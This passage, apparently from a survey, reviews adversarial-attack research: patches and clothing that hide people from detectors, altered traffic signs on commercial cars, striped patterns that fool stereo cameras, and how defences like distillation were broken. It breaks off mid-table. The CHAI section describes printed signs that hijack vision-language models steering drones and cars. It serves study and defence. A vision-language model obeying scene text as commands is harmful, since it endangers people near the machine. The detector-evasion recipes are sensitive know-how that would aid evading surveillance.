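The group optimised patches to make ImageNet networks return the label "toaster". They optimised one patch on five networks and tested it on the same five. In a black-box test, they optimised a patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth. For each patch size, they measured success on 400 pictures with the patch at random positions. Larger patches worked more reliably, and the optimised patches were far more effective than a photograph of a real toaster. Changing a single pixel can be enough for an untargeted attack on one small picture, but a patch must cover much more than that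 to reliably produce a chosen label on any picture, on a network the attacker has not seen.

The physical test was a demonstration and did not measure a success rate. VGG-16 labelled a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% confidence when the printed patch was placed beside the banana. The group recommended keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright. The patch also had some effect on a phone app they had not used in the optimisation, but only when the patch filled a significant part of the picture. It may have been weaker because they had not restricted it to printable colours.

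Brown's group thought the patch worked because a classifier must give one label to a scene with several objects, so it learns to pick the most prominent one. They expected an object detector to detect a toaster and leave its other detections unchanged. But in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) optimised a patch against the YOLOv3 detector that suppressed nearly all of its detections without covering any of the objects. They also showed the patch working live through a webcam.

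### Eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, published a year before the patch, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) confined an attack to a pair of printed eyeglass frames. They wanted to fool face recognition without alerting bystanders, and to let the wearer plausibly deny any intention to deceive.

They studied two goals: dodging, in which the system mistakes the wearer for any other person, and impersonation, in which it mistakes the wearer for one chosen person. Impersonation is harder for the same reason that targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones.

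The attack adjusts only the pixels on the frames and looks for a pattern that works across many photographs of the wearer, because the position of the head varies. Besides the non-printability score, it has a smoothness term called total variation:

> TV = Σ √[(p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))²]

The sum measures how much each pixel differs from the neighbours below it and to its right. A pixel with a value of 0.5 adds 0.14 if both neighbours are 0.6, and 0.71 if both are 1. Minimising the sum favours broad areas of similar colour, which cameras preserve better than fine detail.

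Three of the paper's authors wore the printed frames. Each succeeded at dodging at least 80% of the time. Success at impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time and a woman passed as a male colleague 88% of the time, but another man passed as the actor Clive Owen only 16.13% of the time.

These were white-box attacks on networks that the group had adapted to recognise the participants. One network could recognise ten people and the other 143, so the success rates may not apply to a system with thousands of enrolled faces. Tests on three participants show that the attack is possible, but not how well it would work for people in general.

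### Why people are hard to hide from a detector

Surveillance software has to detect a person before it can identify them. A detector makes many overlapping predictions about where objects are, and an attacker has to defeat these to avoid being detected.

YOLOv2, the usual target in this research, divides a picture into 32 × 32 pixel cells and predicts five candidate boxes for each cell. A 640 × 640 pixel picture therefore has 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 candidates. Each has an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object. Many boxes overlap the same person, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest confidence and discards the others.

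Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, point out that this step helps the detector withstand attacks. If an attack suppresses the best box, the detector uses the next best, so the attack must suppress every box that could represent the person. If 100 boxes overlapped a person and an attack had a 99% chance of suppressing each one, independently of the others, the person would disappear only 37% of the time. In practice, neighbouring boxes depend on many of the same pixels, so a pattern that suppresses one often suppresses others too.

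### A printed board

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of their body. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas people differ in clothing, size and pose. The group therefore optimised the patch over many photographs of pedestrians:

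1. Run YOLOv2 on the photographs to find the people.
2. Paste the patch onto the centre of each person, with random changes in size, brightness, contrast and noise, and a rotation of up to 20 degrees.
3. Run YOLOv2 again and record the highest objectness score.
4. Adjust the patch to reduce this score, plus penalties for unprintable colours and for total variation.

The detector supplies the boxes, so nobody has to label the photographs. An attacker could use footage from the location they plan to enter.

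The group also tried reducing the score for the class "person", and reducing the product of the two scores. The table shows how many people YOLOv2 still detected in test pictures with the patch added digitally.

| Patch | People detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Optimised against the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Optimised against both scores | 39.3% |
| Optimised against objectness | 26.5% |

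The first figure is 100% because the group counted only people YOLOv2 had found without a patch. Covering part of the body accounts for about 13 percentage points of the reduction, as measured with the noise patch. Attacking the class score tended to make YOLOv2 classify the person as some other object. One patch came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one.

For the physical test, the group filmed people holding a printed copy of the patch. They report that it generally worked when held in the right position, but give no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, which has a very different design.

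### From posters to sweatshirts

Wu's group measured physical success more carefully. Their attack reduces every high objectness score instead of only the highest. With sᵢ for the score of candidate i, where a positive score means a detection, the loss is

> Σ over i of max(sᵢ + 1, 0)²

Scores of 2, 0.5 and −3 contribute 9, 2.25 and 0. The attack therefore works mostly on the strongest candidates and not at all on those already far below the detection threshold.

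In digital tests, a patch made for YOLOv2 reduced the detector's average precision for people from 63.6% to 10.7%, while a plain grey patch reduced it only to 48.0%. The same patch reduced the average precision of a Faster R-CNN detector from 82.2% to 21.5%, slightly more than a patch made for Faster R-CNN did. Patches made for Faster R-CNN were less effective against YOLO.

The group then printed ten patches as posters and photographed people holding them in 15 places. The posters worked less well than the digital versions. To find out why, the group printed photographs of people and dressed these "paper dolls" in small paper patches. These patches were accurate reproductions but worked only slightly better than the posters, so the group concluded that most of the loss in effectiveness came from the camera and its image processing.

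One poster was the best YOLOv2 patch held upside down. It performed poorly, so the attack requires the particular pattern, not just any busy design of the same size.

Finally, the group printed patterns on clothing and took 360 photographs. Sweatshirts with the pattern designed to fool YOLOv2 hid the wearer from it about half the time but worked poorly against other detectors. FCOS, which the posters had fooled easily, was quite robust against the clothing. The researchers suggest that a patterned shirt looks more like the clothes in the detector's training data than a poster does.

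### Modelling how cloth folds

A shirt wrinkles as the wearer moves, which distorts the printed pattern in ways that rotation and scaling can't reproduce. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured these distortions by printing a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filming someone walking in it and tracking the corners of the squares from frame to frame.

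From the corners, they calculated how every other point on the shirt had moved, using a thin plate spline. For a point at (φ, ψ), the movement in one direction is

> Δ = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ · U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

where rᵢ is the distance to corner i. The first three terms shift, stretch or tilt the shirt as if it were a flat sheet, and the sum adds the bends. The constants come from fitting the formula to the measured corners. During optimisation, the attack applies the resulting distortions to the pattern, along with the usual changes in view and lighting. It also converts each colour to the shade that appears when printed on fabric, based on 960 measured samples.

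In the tests, two or three people walked in front of a phone camera, one of them wearing the shirt. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and still found a person in ordinary clothes.

| Pattern on the shirt | Detector | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cloth model | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| Without cloth model | YOLOv2 | 48% | 37% |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 24% | 18% |
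| With cloth model | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |
| Without cloth model | Faster R-CNN | 34% | 26% |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 22% | 14% |

The cloth model raised the physical success rate by 20 percentage points on each detector (21 on Faster R-CNN). Wu's group had also tried thin plate splines, but they made the attack worse, probably because the distortions made optimisation harder. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues took their distortions from real shirts in motion, whereas Wu's group used random ones to imitate crumpling. Wu's group also tested with still photographs, in which the cloth may have moved less.

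The T-shirt worked well only up to about 20 degrees from straight ahead and 4 metres from the camera. At 30 degrees, part of the pattern was out of view and success dropped sharply, and beyond 7 metres the camera couldn't see the pattern clearly. Success was 63% when the wearer ran in place but 32% when they sat down, which hid more of the shirt.

It also rarely fooled a detector it wasn't made for. In digital tests, patterns made for either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN fooled the other in 10–13% of frames. Optimising against both at once, with more weight on whichever was harder to fool, raised success to 53% on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN. Weighting them equally gave 60% and 32%.

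### Comparing digital and physical results

The studies measure success in different ways, so the loss within each study is more informative than the ranking between them.

| Study | Digital result | Physical result |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, board | 73.5% of people hidden | No rate given |
| Wu and colleagues, sweatshirt | Average precision 63.6% → 10.7% | About 50% of photographs |
| Xu and colleagues, T-shirt | 74% of frames | 57% of frames |
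| *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), clothing | 86.56% | Up to 100% standing still, up to 77% moving |

All the figures are for YOLOv2. The last study also modelled wrinkles and the curve of the body. Its physical results are the best it achieved under each condition, so the 100% doesn't mean the clothing generally worked better in reality than on a computer.

The detection threshold also affects these rates. The T-shirt tests ignored detections with a confidence below 0.7, while Thys's group used a threshold of 0.4. A person detected with a confidence of 0.6 would count as hidden in the first study and visible in the second. An operator who lowers the threshold will detect more people wearing such clothing but will also get more false alarms.

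### Video, tracking and infrared

An attack that succeeds in 57% of frames still leaves the person detected in the other 43%, which would set off an alarm that needs only one detection. Many surveillance systems also include a tracker, which links detections over time and can keep following a person through short gaps. If a tracker gave up after ten frames without a detection, and each frame had an independent 57% chance of a miss, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about 0.4%. Real misses cluster, because the same pose or angle lasts for several frames, so long gaps would be more common than this.

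Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that researchers should measure how long an attack lasts and whether the system keeps assigning each person the right identity. Even an attack that hides no one can make the tracker swap two people's identities, and the error can persist after both are clearly visible again. They cite PapMOT (2024), which uses a printed patch to disrupt the tracking of several people at once, but note that attacks on trackers are still rarer than attacks on detectors.

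Thermal cameras record heat, so colours printed on a shirt may have little effect on them. Researchers have instead used small light bulbs, heated or cooled blocks and special clothing to change how a person appears in infrared. Systems that combine visible and thermal cameras are harder to evade, because one object has to work against both sensors. In 2023, Wei and colleagues demonstrated a patch that did this, and later work has extended the approach to more detectors and to clothing.

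Dela Cruz and colleagues give no success rates for these attacks, so their survey can't show how much less effective the attacks are against a complete system than on a single frame. They find that most studies test attacks only digitally or at short range in a laboratory. Far fewer also vary the distance and camera, follow people over time and include infrared.

### Strength and concealment

The early person patches were brightly coloured and conspicuous. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), their designers did not restrict how the patches looked. A guard might overlook a patterned sweatshirt but would probably notice someone holding a large printed board to their chest.

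Making a pattern look natural usually weakens it, because the attacker has fewer colours and shapes to choose from. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general conflict between making an attack strong and making it hard to notice. For example, the brightness-restricted patch from the section on printing succeeded less often than an unrestricted one, especially after simulated printing errors.

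An ordinary picture that resembles an adversarial pattern is a poor substitute for one. Wu's group noticed that their best YOLOv2 patch looked like a crowded painting by Georges Seurat, so they tested a piece of the painting. It reduced YOLOv2's average precision to 43.4%, compared with 48.0% for plain grey and 10.7% for the optimised patch.

Attacks can sometimes be made less conspicuous and still work. Brown's group disguised their toaster patch as a tie-dye peace sign and found that it kept much of its effect. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) returned to eyeglass frames and trained a network to generate the designs. They report that the new frames were both more robust and less conspicuous than earlier ones, so at least some early patterns were more visible than they needed to be.

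Dela Cruz and colleagues describe thermally activated clothing, published in 2026, that looks ordinary until the wearer switches it on. A pattern then appears that targets both visible-light and infrared cameras. A guard who checked the wearer beforehand would see nothing unusual, and a test of the inactive clothing would miss the attack.

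## Physical attacks on complete vehicles and robots

A surveillance tracker can follow a person through frames in which the detector misses them. A car's software can combine many frames before it reacts to a road sign, so an attack that fools the model in most frames may have no effect on the car. System-level success is judged by what the whole product does, such as whether a car registers a stop sign or which roof a drone lands on.

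### Altered signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial traffic sign recognition system. It reports that speed limit signs, altered without access to the car's software, consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions. The few tests on commercial cars before 2025 each covered one vehicle model, sometimes unnamed, so they couldn't show how common the weakness was.

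In 2025, a group from the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University published what it describes as the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial cars. It used:

- four car models with built-in traffic-sign recognition
- three published hiding attacks, which try to make a detector miss a sign that is there: RP2 (the method behind the stop-sign stickers) and two others known as SIB and FTE
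- two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN
- two types of sign, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

The group had no access to the cars' own models, so it optimised the patterns on the surrogates and relied on transfer. It tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, with three runs for each. (The full set would be 48, but probably not every car recognised both types of sign.)

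The attack failed in 28 of the 30 combinations. It succeeded in every run of the other two, which both involved the stop-sign function of the same car. The average success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Three runs are too few to show how reliable any one combination is. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three, so the two successful combinations may be less reliable than they look. The evidence for the overall result is much stronger. If every combination had a true success rate of 51.6%, only three or four of the 30 would be expected to fail in all three runs.

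The group estimates that its test covered at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. It listed five car models, including one it had not tested, so that readers couldn't tell exactly which cars it had used.

The cars were driven only at 5 miles an hour on sunny afternoons, in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Rain, darkness or low sun might make an altered sign harder to recognise, but could also obscure the pattern. The low speed probably made the attacks harder, since a car at 5 miles an hour has a sign in view for five times as long as one at 25, which gives it more chances to detect the sign.

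The gap between 6.67% and 51.6% probably exists partly because the original papers mostly measured success on academic models, and the attacks transfer poorly to the manufacturers' private ones. The group also found that a feature of the cars' software makes extra chances to detect a sign especially valuable.

### Spatial memorisation

Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its position or otherwise no longer needed to react to it. The Irvine group calls this spatial memorisation. It is useful in ordinary driving because a sign can leave the camera's view before the car reaches the place where the sign applies.

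Memorisation makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier, because the system stores a sign after a single detection. A hiding attack must therefore prevent every detection of a real sign, whereas an appearing attack only has to cause one detection of a sign that isn't there.

Suppose the system looks at the scene at n separate moments, and an attack has the same independent chance p of succeeding at each. The chance that it succeeds overall is

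> **Hiding attack:** pⁿ
>
> **Appearing attack:** 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the results for ten moments.

| Success at each moment | Hiding attack overall | Appearing attack overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 34.9% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 90.4% | Almost 100% |

The hiding attack would score 90% and the appearing attack 10% if success were measured by the share of frames in which each attack works. But on a car with memorisation, the appearing attack would succeed almost twice as often as the hiding attack.

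In practice, an attack's results at different moments aren't independent, because neighbouring frames show the sign from nearly the same place in nearly the same light. In the extreme case, where an attack works at every moment or at none, both kinds of attack succeed with probability p. The Irvine group therefore concludes that hiding attacks are at least as hard as appearing attacks.

The group designed new system-level metrics that account for memorisation in both kinds of attack, and used them to reassess earlier work. By these metrics, the success rates of the two kinds can differ by at least 93.8 percentage points. In the simplified model above, an attack that works half the time at each of five moments produces this gap, with 96.9% success for appearing and 3.1% for hiding. The group also found that the older metrics, which measure only the model's performance, can differ from system-level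 success by about 50 points.

Lu and colleagues had expected a car to discard occasional errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames. A majority vote protects against an appearing attack that works in 10% of frames, but not against a hiding attack that works in 90% of them. A car that memorises an object after a single detection resists that hiding attack but is vulnerable to the appearing attack.

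A car could also require several detections in a row before it stores a sign. With three in a row and ten independent moments, an appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment would succeed in less than 1% of approaches, instead of 65% when one detection is enough. But a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would succeed in more than 99%, instead of 35%, so the designer has to choose which error matters more.

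The 6.67% figure applies only to hiding attacks, so it doesn't show that these systems are safe from false signs. Two members of the Irvine group have since studied false signs with Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. In such an attack, the attacker tries to make a pattern that a car's model recognizes as a real traffic sign but that looks harmless to people.

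The consequences also depend on how the car uses the sign it detects. If the car only displays the sign on the dashboard, the driver can notice the mistake. If the car uses the sign to control its speed, a false stop sign could cause sudden braking and a false speed limit could cause speeding.

### Printed commands for vision-language models

The attacks on sign recognition all rely on patterns optimised with gradients, but ordinary words can mislead a newer kind of target, the vision-language model. Such a model takes pictures and a written prompt and answers in text, and researchers have begun to use these models to make decisions for cars and drones. The model can read writing in the scene and may treat it as an instruction.

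Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI*, using signs that people can also read. The name is short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where "embodied" means the model controls a machine. The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters, but is assumed to know its task and prompt, and can test signs on it beforehand. An automated search picks the signs' wording and colours without using gradients.

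The group attacked two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B, in four settings:

- **Emergency landing.** A drone must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one.
- **Object tracking.** CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, must find a particular police car, and the attacker wants it to pick a civilian car.
- **Driving.** DriveLM, a driving system, must choose an action such as braking or turning, and the attacker wants a different one.
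- **Robot car.** A small robot must stop because another robot is in its way, and the attacker wants it to proceed.

The drone pictures came from simulators. The driving pictures were photographs of real streets, and the group added the signs digitally. Only the robot tests used printed signs. The table shows the share of cases in which the model returned the attacker's chosen answer on pictures that were not used in the search.

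| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing, simulated | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Object tracking, simulated | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving, digital sign | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

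The columns without a sign show how often the models give the attacker's answer anyway. InternVL did so in a third of the driving cases, so the sign added only about 18 points there, compared with about 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading. If they are right, making a model better at reading signs could also make it easier to attack.

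The reported success rates vary. The introduction to *CHAI* gives a best result of 95.5% for object tracking, but the highest result it reports for the pictures used in the search is 92.5%. *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come*, an article on the Italian motoring site MotorBox, gives 68.1% for emergency landing, whereas the February 2026 version of the paper gives 72.75%. These differences are too small to affect the main finding.

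### How much optimisation the signs needed

Unlike most physical attacks described so far, the signs were not obviously less effective when printed. GPT-4o followed the printed signs at least as often as the digital ones, although the comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Printers and cameras preserve large, high-contrast letters well, and signs are designed to be readable from a distance and at an angle.

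However, a sign with a suitable message doesn't always work. In one street scene, DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but went ahead when the word appeared in different colours. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports that nobody fully understands why such details matter.

Burbano's group measured how much wording and colour each contributed. In the emergency landing task with GPT-4o, optimised colours with poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 25.5%, and the full method 72.75%. In object tracking, well-chosen words in plain colours already reached 86.5%, so the colour search added little. SceneTAP, an earlier method in which a language model writes the text and no search refines it, scored 6.25% in the landing task and 77% in object tracking.

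As in other physical attacks, the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see. Optimising a separate sign for each landing picture raised success on those pictures from 72.75% to 84.35%, but success on new pictures fell to 48.4%, compared with 71.4% for signs optimised over several pictures at once. Averaging over many views therefore helps for the same reason as in expectation over transformation.

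Gradients seem to offer little advantage. With full access to InternVL, the group used gradients to optimise the colour and position of the text, but got essentially the same success as with the black-box search. It also tried conventional adversarial patches in the landing task, which succeeded 10% of the time when they covered 5.5% of the picture and 40% when they covered 64%. That test used a third model, LLaVA-v1.6, and only one way of making patches, so it doesn't prove that words are generally more effective than patterns.

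A simulated rain filter did not stop the attack either. In the landing task, GPT-4o followed the sign 72% of the time with rain and 71.4% without. InternVL's rate rose by about ten points in both drone tasks. The rise may be chance, since rain is unlikely to make a sign easier to read and InternVL's results already varied by about ten points.

The group also showed signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English that made DriveLM turn left. These examples matter because bystanders might not understand a sign in another language. The paper doesn't give a separate success rate for each language.

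### From a wrong answer to a wrong movement

A model's wrong answer leads to an accident only if the machine acts on it. The robot tests counted the commands the model gave for photographs from the robot's camera, with the obstacle and sign in different positions and under different lighting. The tests show that a printed sign can change the command, but the rates don't measure how many collisions would follow.

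The experiment also lacked a control that used a blank sign or one with irrelevant words, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the message. For the comparison without an attack, the researchers instead removed the objects that carried the signs. GPT-4o's explanations do suggest that the message mattered. In one case, it output a decision to proceed with an explanation that mentioned a possible collision but cited the sign as evidence that the way was safe.

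The group ran a more complete test in AirSim, a flight simulator, where the model's answers determined which of two roofs a simulated drone landed on as its height, its angle and the lighting changed. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof, but with a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs.

None of the tests involved a production car. MotorBox notes that they used general-purpose models, which differ from the more specialised systems in cars on sale, and Ismail likewise says the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing vehicles yet. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 date from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. The three main tasks used only a little over a hundred pictures in total.

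A car may have to obey a handwritten diversion sign or a board held up by a road worker, so making the model ignore writing in the scene could cause it to miss real instructions. Burbano and colleagues argue that the machine should instead check whether an instruction is appropriate in its current situation.

A separate emergency brake would provide some protection, because it could react to the distance of an obstacle without interpreting any words. Ismail similarly says of older sign attacks that a car that misses a stop sign will still sense crossing traffic and brake. This protection depends on an accurate distance measurement.

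### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Many robots, drones and cars measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, while a distant one hardly shifts. The shift, measured in pixels, is called the disparity, and

> distance = f · B / disparity

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. With f = 700 and B = 0.12 metres, a disparity of 12 pixels means that the object is 7 metres away.

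To find the disparity, the software takes a small area of the left picture and looks for the best match in the right one. On a surface with stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the areas at disparities of 8, 12 and 16 pixels all look alike. They correspond to distances of 10.5, 7 and 5.25 metres, and the software may pick the wrong one. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, express this as

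> C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C is the mismatch at pixel x for disparity d, s is the spacing of the pattern in pixels and n is any whole number.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) report in *Illusion of Depth* that simple repeating patterns let an attacker finely control the estimated distance of a real obstacle. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and to the calibration that aligns their two pictures. The attack doesn't require adversarial machine learning, because both conventional matching algorithms and neural networks have the weakness.

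The group tested a wide range of targets:

- two conventional matching algorithms, BM and SGBM
- three neural networks, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch
- SGM-DDC, which combines stereo pictures with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light
- two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435.

On the ZED2, the attack could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer.

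University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made the perception system place part of the vehicle closer than it was. In a real-world evaluation, an attack lasting half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. Tests in the CARLA simulator showed that the attack could also work at speeds of up to 40 kilometres an hour.

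This result is stronger than an error in single pictures because it includes the software's decision to brake. But it doesn't establish that a car on sale to the public would brake, since a manufacturer may combine its sensors differently or require a longer warning.

As with road signs, the direction of the error affects how long it must last. Making an obstacle seem closer resembles an appearing attack, because one brief false reading can trigger the brakes. To cause a collision by making an obstacle seem farther away, an attacker would have to keep up the error until the car could no longer stop. The half-second result is therefore much stronger evidence for the danger of unnecessary braking than for the danger of a missed obstacle.

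In 2022, Zhou, Yan and colleagues had already used projected light to make ZED and Intel RealSense cameras detect false obstacles. Their attack, DoubleStar, exploited lens flare (the bright spots that strong light creates inside a lens) and weaknesses in stereo matching. The newer work shows that a regular pattern on a real object can be enough to mislead these cameras.

But repetition alone may not be enough. In *DepthVanish*, Xing and colleagues found that repeated textures which misled stereo systems in digital tests performed poorly as physical patches. In one example, a simple repeated patch left the estimated distance at 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres. They then optimised the structure of the pattern.

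The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on how the pattern lines up with the camera's pixels. In the example above, a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels in the camera's picture allows certain false distances, and a different spacing allows others. The edges of a patch, or the surface around it, may also help the software find the correct match by providing information that the pattern lacks. A repeated pattern chosen without regard to the camera could therefore have no effect, even though a carefully chosen one causes a large error.

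Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that existing defences did not stop their attack. They propose using the similarity scores from the matching process to detect and suppress false distances. This could also be useful when nobody is attacking the system. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the University of Florida that these errors can occur naturally, and fences and other regularly spaced objects can produce the same kind of repeating pattern.

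## How stronger and cheaper attacks changed the testing of defences

Most researchers test a defence, such as the check on matching scores for stereo cameras, by attacking the defended model and reporting its robust accuracy. That figure is only an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it.

A lower limit requires a proof, such as those Wong's group obtained for small MNIST networks. Defenders therefore have the harder job. Zhang (2026) points out in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that an attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model, while people expect a defence to work across many models and datasets and against attackers who adapt to it.

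### Defensive distillation

In 2016, defensive distillation looked like one of the strongest defences available. It adds a constant T, called the temperature, to the softmax function:

> probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here z stands for the logits. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
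2. Run it on the training pictures and record the probabilities it gives to every class.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce these probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

Carlini and Wagner report that, in the original tests, defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Raising the distillation temperature T also seemed to strengthen the defence, as would be expected if it worked. On MNIST, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

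Attacks that followed the gradient failed on distilled networks because of rounding. During training, the softmax divides every logit by a temperature of 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the logits and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. After training, the defender sets the temperature back to 1, but the logits stay large. If the correct class leads by 500, a wrong class gets a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it makes no progress.

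Dividing the logits by T before the softmax was enough to make the old L-BFGS attack work again. FGSM still failed after this repair, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Their own attacks, which use the logits directly, succeeded on every picture. With random target labels, the average L2 perturbation rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled but still amounts to less than 3/255 per colour value. Raising the temperature had almost no effect on the perturbation size the L2 attack needed, so the earlier trend had only reflected how quickly the old attacks broke down.

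Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made high-confidence adversarial examples for an ordinary network, and these transferred to the distilled network. They therefore recommend this transfer test for any new defence.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking: the adversarial examples remain, but the gradient no longer leads to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

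- **One step beats many.** An iterative attack has more freedom than a single step, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows, and more.
- **An unlimited budget doesn't give 100% success.** With no limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.
- **Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.** The test is to try 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
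- **A larger budget doesn't help.** Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so success should rise with the budget.

A defender's own results can contain signs that an attack was too weak. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. In its creators' tests, a network that combined it with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network. The white-box attack had therefore missed many adversarial examples, and the 80% figure overstated the network's robustness.

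The absence of these signs proves little, since Athalye and his co-authors warn that the list may not cover every case of masking.

### Repairing the gradient

Athalye's group call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design causes it. They describe three kinds and a way to overcome each.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step with no useful slope. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification, 0.63 and 0.64 both become 0.6. The small change doesn't affect the rounded value, so the gradient is zero.

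The fix is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the picture forward through the real defence, but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Since rounding changes the picture only slightly, the attacker can treat it there as changing nothing, as Xu and colleagues later did with the printer and camera. Repeated steps can then push the original 0.63 past 0.65, where it rounds to 0.7 and the network's input changes. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

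For thermometer encoding, BPDA approximates each jump from zero to one with a ramp. On a network that used the encoding without adversarial training, the creators' own attack had left 50% accuracy, while BPDA reduced it to zero with the same limit on perturbation size. When the network also had adversarial training, BPDA reduced accuracy from the reported 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The network had trained against a weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist BPDA.

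**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices. One such defence resizes each picture by a random amount and adds padding in a random place. A gradient computed for one choice may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many choices. This is expectation over transformation, applied to the defence's randomness instead of the camera's viewpoint. The resizing defence's creators had attacked it with a small fixed set of choices, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over more choices as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues ran one and reduced accuracy to zero.

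Another random defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off some of the network's units at random. It was originally tested only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging ten gradients before each one, also reduced its accuracy to zero, though each step required ten times as much computation.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long calculation, such as repeatedly adjusting a picture to make it look more natural. The gradient has to pass back through every stage, and may shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker can avoid passing the gradient through the calculation by searching only among pictures that the calculation would leave unchanged. BPDA also works if the adjusted picture stays close to the original.

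### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye's group tried these methods on nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers had claimed that all nine were robust to white-box attacks, but had not formally proved it.

| Defence | Data | Gradient problem | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
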